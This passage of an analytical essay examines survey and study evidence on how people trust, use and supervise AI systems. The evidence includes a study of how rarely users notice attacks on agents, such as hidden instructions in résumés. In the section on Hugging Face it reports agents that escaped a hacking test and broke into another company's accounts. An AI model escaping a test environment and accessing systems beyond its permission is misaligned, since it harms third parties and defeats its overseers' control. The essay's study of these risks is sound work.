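Much of this failure probably has little to do with attackers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Although nobody was trying to deceive them, they were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence when they had it. People who overlook hidden faults that arise by accident are unlikely to find ones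 that were hidden deliberately.

### Technical professionals and everyone else

Li and colleagues call the lower figures for IT professionals an "Expert's Paradox". In their view, technical people use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output, and assume that the agent is working as it should.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that a technical job is unlikely to give people a large advantage in noticing attacks. With the single notice, the percentages match 14 noticed attacks in 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 in 342 for everyone else. If the groups were equally good at noticing, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. The professionals did worse with all three warnings, which is suggestive, but the combined difference could also be chance.

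The difference between the groups looks larger in the coding tasks. In one, the professionals noticed no attacks and the others noticed 8.1%, though that probably represents about three people. The researchers had also steered the coding tasks towards participants with coding experience, so the "others" may have included capable programmers.

Formal education had a clearer association with noticing attacks. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. People who had never had a bad experience with AI noticed 5.0%, compared with 9.5% for those who had. These are two of the ten factors the researchers examined, and neither association shows cause, but the second is what one would expect if people learn from past failures to look harder.

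Li and colleagues put more weight on a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. Participants who said they had relied on their own judgment noticed 19.6% of attacks, which works out to about 11% for everyone else. Those who had little trust in the AI's answers during the tasks noticed 23%, compared with 7% for those who trusted them more. But noticing something odd may have led participants to trust the answers less and rely on their own judgment. People's trust *before* the tasks predicted much less consistently who would notice attacks.

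We can't infer from this how security professionals compare with lay users, because working in IT is not the same as specialising in security. A security specialist knows, as most people don't, that a document can contain hidden instructions, but can't tell from that alone which of 40 résumés has them. Specialists may have more of an advantage earlier, if they refuse to let an agent that reads strangers' documents also send email. A study that only counts the attacks people notice wouldn't measure that precaution.

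### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most people will never knowingly experience an attack on an AI agent, so they learn about the danger from the news. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, with no outside attacker involved, had escaped a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

People close to computer security drew different lessons from the attack. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a wake-up call and expected such attacks to become one of the most common kinds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports researchers' view that the attack, which reached four accounts, was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Both views can be right, because an attack that better defences would have stopped can still be a warning that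 those defences will be needed often.

The incident should change very little for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, because it is almost no evidence about whether the next letter will contain a mistake. It is better evidence about what capable agents might do with wide access and weak supervision, so the people with most reason to react are those who give agents passwords or let them run unattended. A well-calibrated public might trust chatbots' answers as much as before but be more careful about what it allows agents to do, and a poll question about trust in "AI" would not detect that change.

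The surveys from around that time can't isolate the effect of the incident. Just before it, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share had hardly changed since 2023, so it makes a good baseline, but measuring the incident's effect would require asking the same question afterwards. About a week after the disclosure, Ipsos (2026) asked whom people trusted to create news reports, and 55% trusted humans to do it, down from 59% a year earlier. This doesn't suggest that people turned away from AI, but a year is a long gap, and writing the news has little to do with hacking.

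Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on 5,154 adults surveyed between July 5 and August 1, some before the disclosure and some after. The share who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, barely different from late 2024. Comparing early and late respondents would be more informative about the disclosure's effect, as long as the two groups were otherwise alike.

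A drop in trust measured after the break-in may have started before it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported on July 29 that nearly four in ten US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. The timing is striking, but the change could have begun in any month between the two annual surveys. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), based on tracking up to May, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened. A comparison of autumn 2025 with autumn 2026 might therefore show a fall that began months before the incident. The same caution applies to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a September poll.

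Most Americans were using AI every week in October, so use did not collapse. The surveys don't show whether some of them became more careful about what they let it do.

### Worried people who keep using AI

Before July, pollsters had already noticed that AI use was growing faster than trust in it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% the year before (Quinnipiac University, 2025), a difference within the margin of error.

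Quinnipiac's release describes this as a striking contradiction. A year earlier, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill saw "a healthy amount of skepticism" in nearly the same trust figures. O'Neill's reading is easier to defend, because a person can gain a lot from a source they don't trust. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to find a reference and one minute to check a suggested one. An AI that suggests the right reference only half the time still cuts the average to 16 minutes, provided the user checks every suggestion.

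YouGov's figures from October 2026 seem even more paradoxical. Search Engine Journal reports that 89% of US adults had at least one concern about using AI. Among adults with concerns, 55% used it weekly, compared with 61% of those without.

But "at least one concern" is a very broad category, which groups people who are mildly uneasy about privacy with people who fear for their livelihoods. The unconcerned group is also small. If the sample was about 1,000, that group had roughly 110 people, and a 6-point gap could be due to chance.

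Responses to another question in the same data show that people's opinions of AI were strongly related to whether they used it. Among weekly users, 52% thought AI's effect on society had been positive and 22% thought it negative. Among people who never used it, 6% thought the effect positive and 75% negative. YouGov's Rishad Dsouza notes that the data can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether optimists are more likely to start using it.

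Across countries, however, the pattern is the opposite. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The daily users may not be the fearful ones, because people who rarely use AI could account for most of the fear in these countries.

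### Four explanations

People seem to limit what they let AI decide. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. But institutions make those decisions about people, and the public is less strict about its own use of AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many Americans regularly used AI for questions about health and budgeting. In Quinnipiac's 2026 survey, 20% sought medical advice from it, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Some of those questions will have been trivial, such as what a word on a prescription means, so the gap between worry and use may exist partly because people use AI where errors do little harm, but that doesn't explain all of it.

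Worried people may check AI's output more, though there is some evidence against this. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. This evidence is limited because someone who left one answer unchecked may have checked nearly all the others, and some answers aren't worth checking. More importantly, people's accounts of their own checking are a poor guide to what it achieves. Three-quarters of the participants in *Are You Sure?* said they often checked AI's output, but how vigilant they said they were made no difference to how many attacks they noticed.

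Some people have little choice about using AI. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults had a job that required it, while 44% used it for work. If all of those required to use it did, job requirements could account for as much as 70% of use at work. They can't account for much of the private use that 68% of adults reported, although people also come across AI answers inside products they already used.

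Finally, general worry may not reach particular decisions. I find it useful here to look at what people worry about.

In YouGov's data, the most common concerns were privacy (63%) and people becoming over-reliant on AI (53%), followed by distrust of AI companies (48%) and doubts about accuracy (46%). Of these, only doubts about accuracy are a direct reason to doubt an answer. Expecting AI to destroy jobs, as 71% of adults in Pew's June survey did, is no reason to think it will get a recipe wrong. Just Capital found that 78% of daily users supported pausing or slowing AI development. This is a view about companies and governments, and people can hold it while using AI every day.

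This explanation accounts for more of the gap than the other three, and it makes most of the gap look reasonable. People whose worry is relevant but who still don't act on it are harder to excuse. Li and colleagues believe they saw this in a task where the agent wrote a medical report. Participants rated the attack in that task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. They gave those ratings after the tasks, though, so they may not have been thinking about the danger while they worked. People can also take more care and still miss an attack, so the low rate doesn't show that they weren't trying.

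### What a poll can't show about reliance

Two people could both tell a pollster that they use AI every week and trust it "some of the time", even if one opens the source behind every claim and the other pastes the answers straight into reports. The first may be relying on AI appropriately and the second far too much. Telling them apart would require knowing which answers each person accepted and how many of those were right.

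Survey questions about permission have a similar weakness. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 68% of respondents said they wouldn't let AI act without specific approval. But approval can become routine, as it did for many users of coding agents, so wanting to be asked doesn't show how carefully someone would check each request.

A steady average can also hide large changes. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026 and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved. AI is unlikely to have become less reliable for one party and more reliable for the other, so something other than reliability must explain much of the change.

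Polls also struggle to identify experts. At best, most of them separate out daily users, who have experience with the tools but may not understand them. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%.

### Whether one company's failure lowers trust in others

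How far distrust should spread depends on the cause of the failure. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of training methods that every laboratory uses, people have reason to be warier of agents from Google and Anthropic too. They have much less reason if the cause was poor supervision at OpenAI alone.

People distinguish between AI companies, and they can also blame an individual for an incident. In a Harris poll of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, reported by The Washington Times (2026) in May, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents blamed Elon Musk personally for an earlier AI incident, and 13% had not heard of it.

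These results don't rule out spillover, because companies with different reputations can still lose trust together. People also can't blame a company they don't know. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic, compared with at least 92% for each of the largest technology firms. A person who has never heard of OpenAI may remember the break-in only as something "AI" did, and so think less of every company's product.

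Other industries offer precedents for that. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* recalls that after the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, public opposition led Germany to shut down its nuclear plants. But that was a political decision about a technology that voters didn't operate themselves. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day can weigh that experience against the news, and may want stricter rules for the industry without using the chatbot any less.

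The experiments in which people carried an impression of an AI from one task to the next make it plausible that some distrust spreads from one company's AI to another's, but each experiment used only one AI. A direct test would have a random half of participants read about a failure at one company, then give all participants advice from that company's system and from a rival's. If those who read about the failure accepted less of the rival's advice than the others did, distrust would have spread to the rival and changed what people do.
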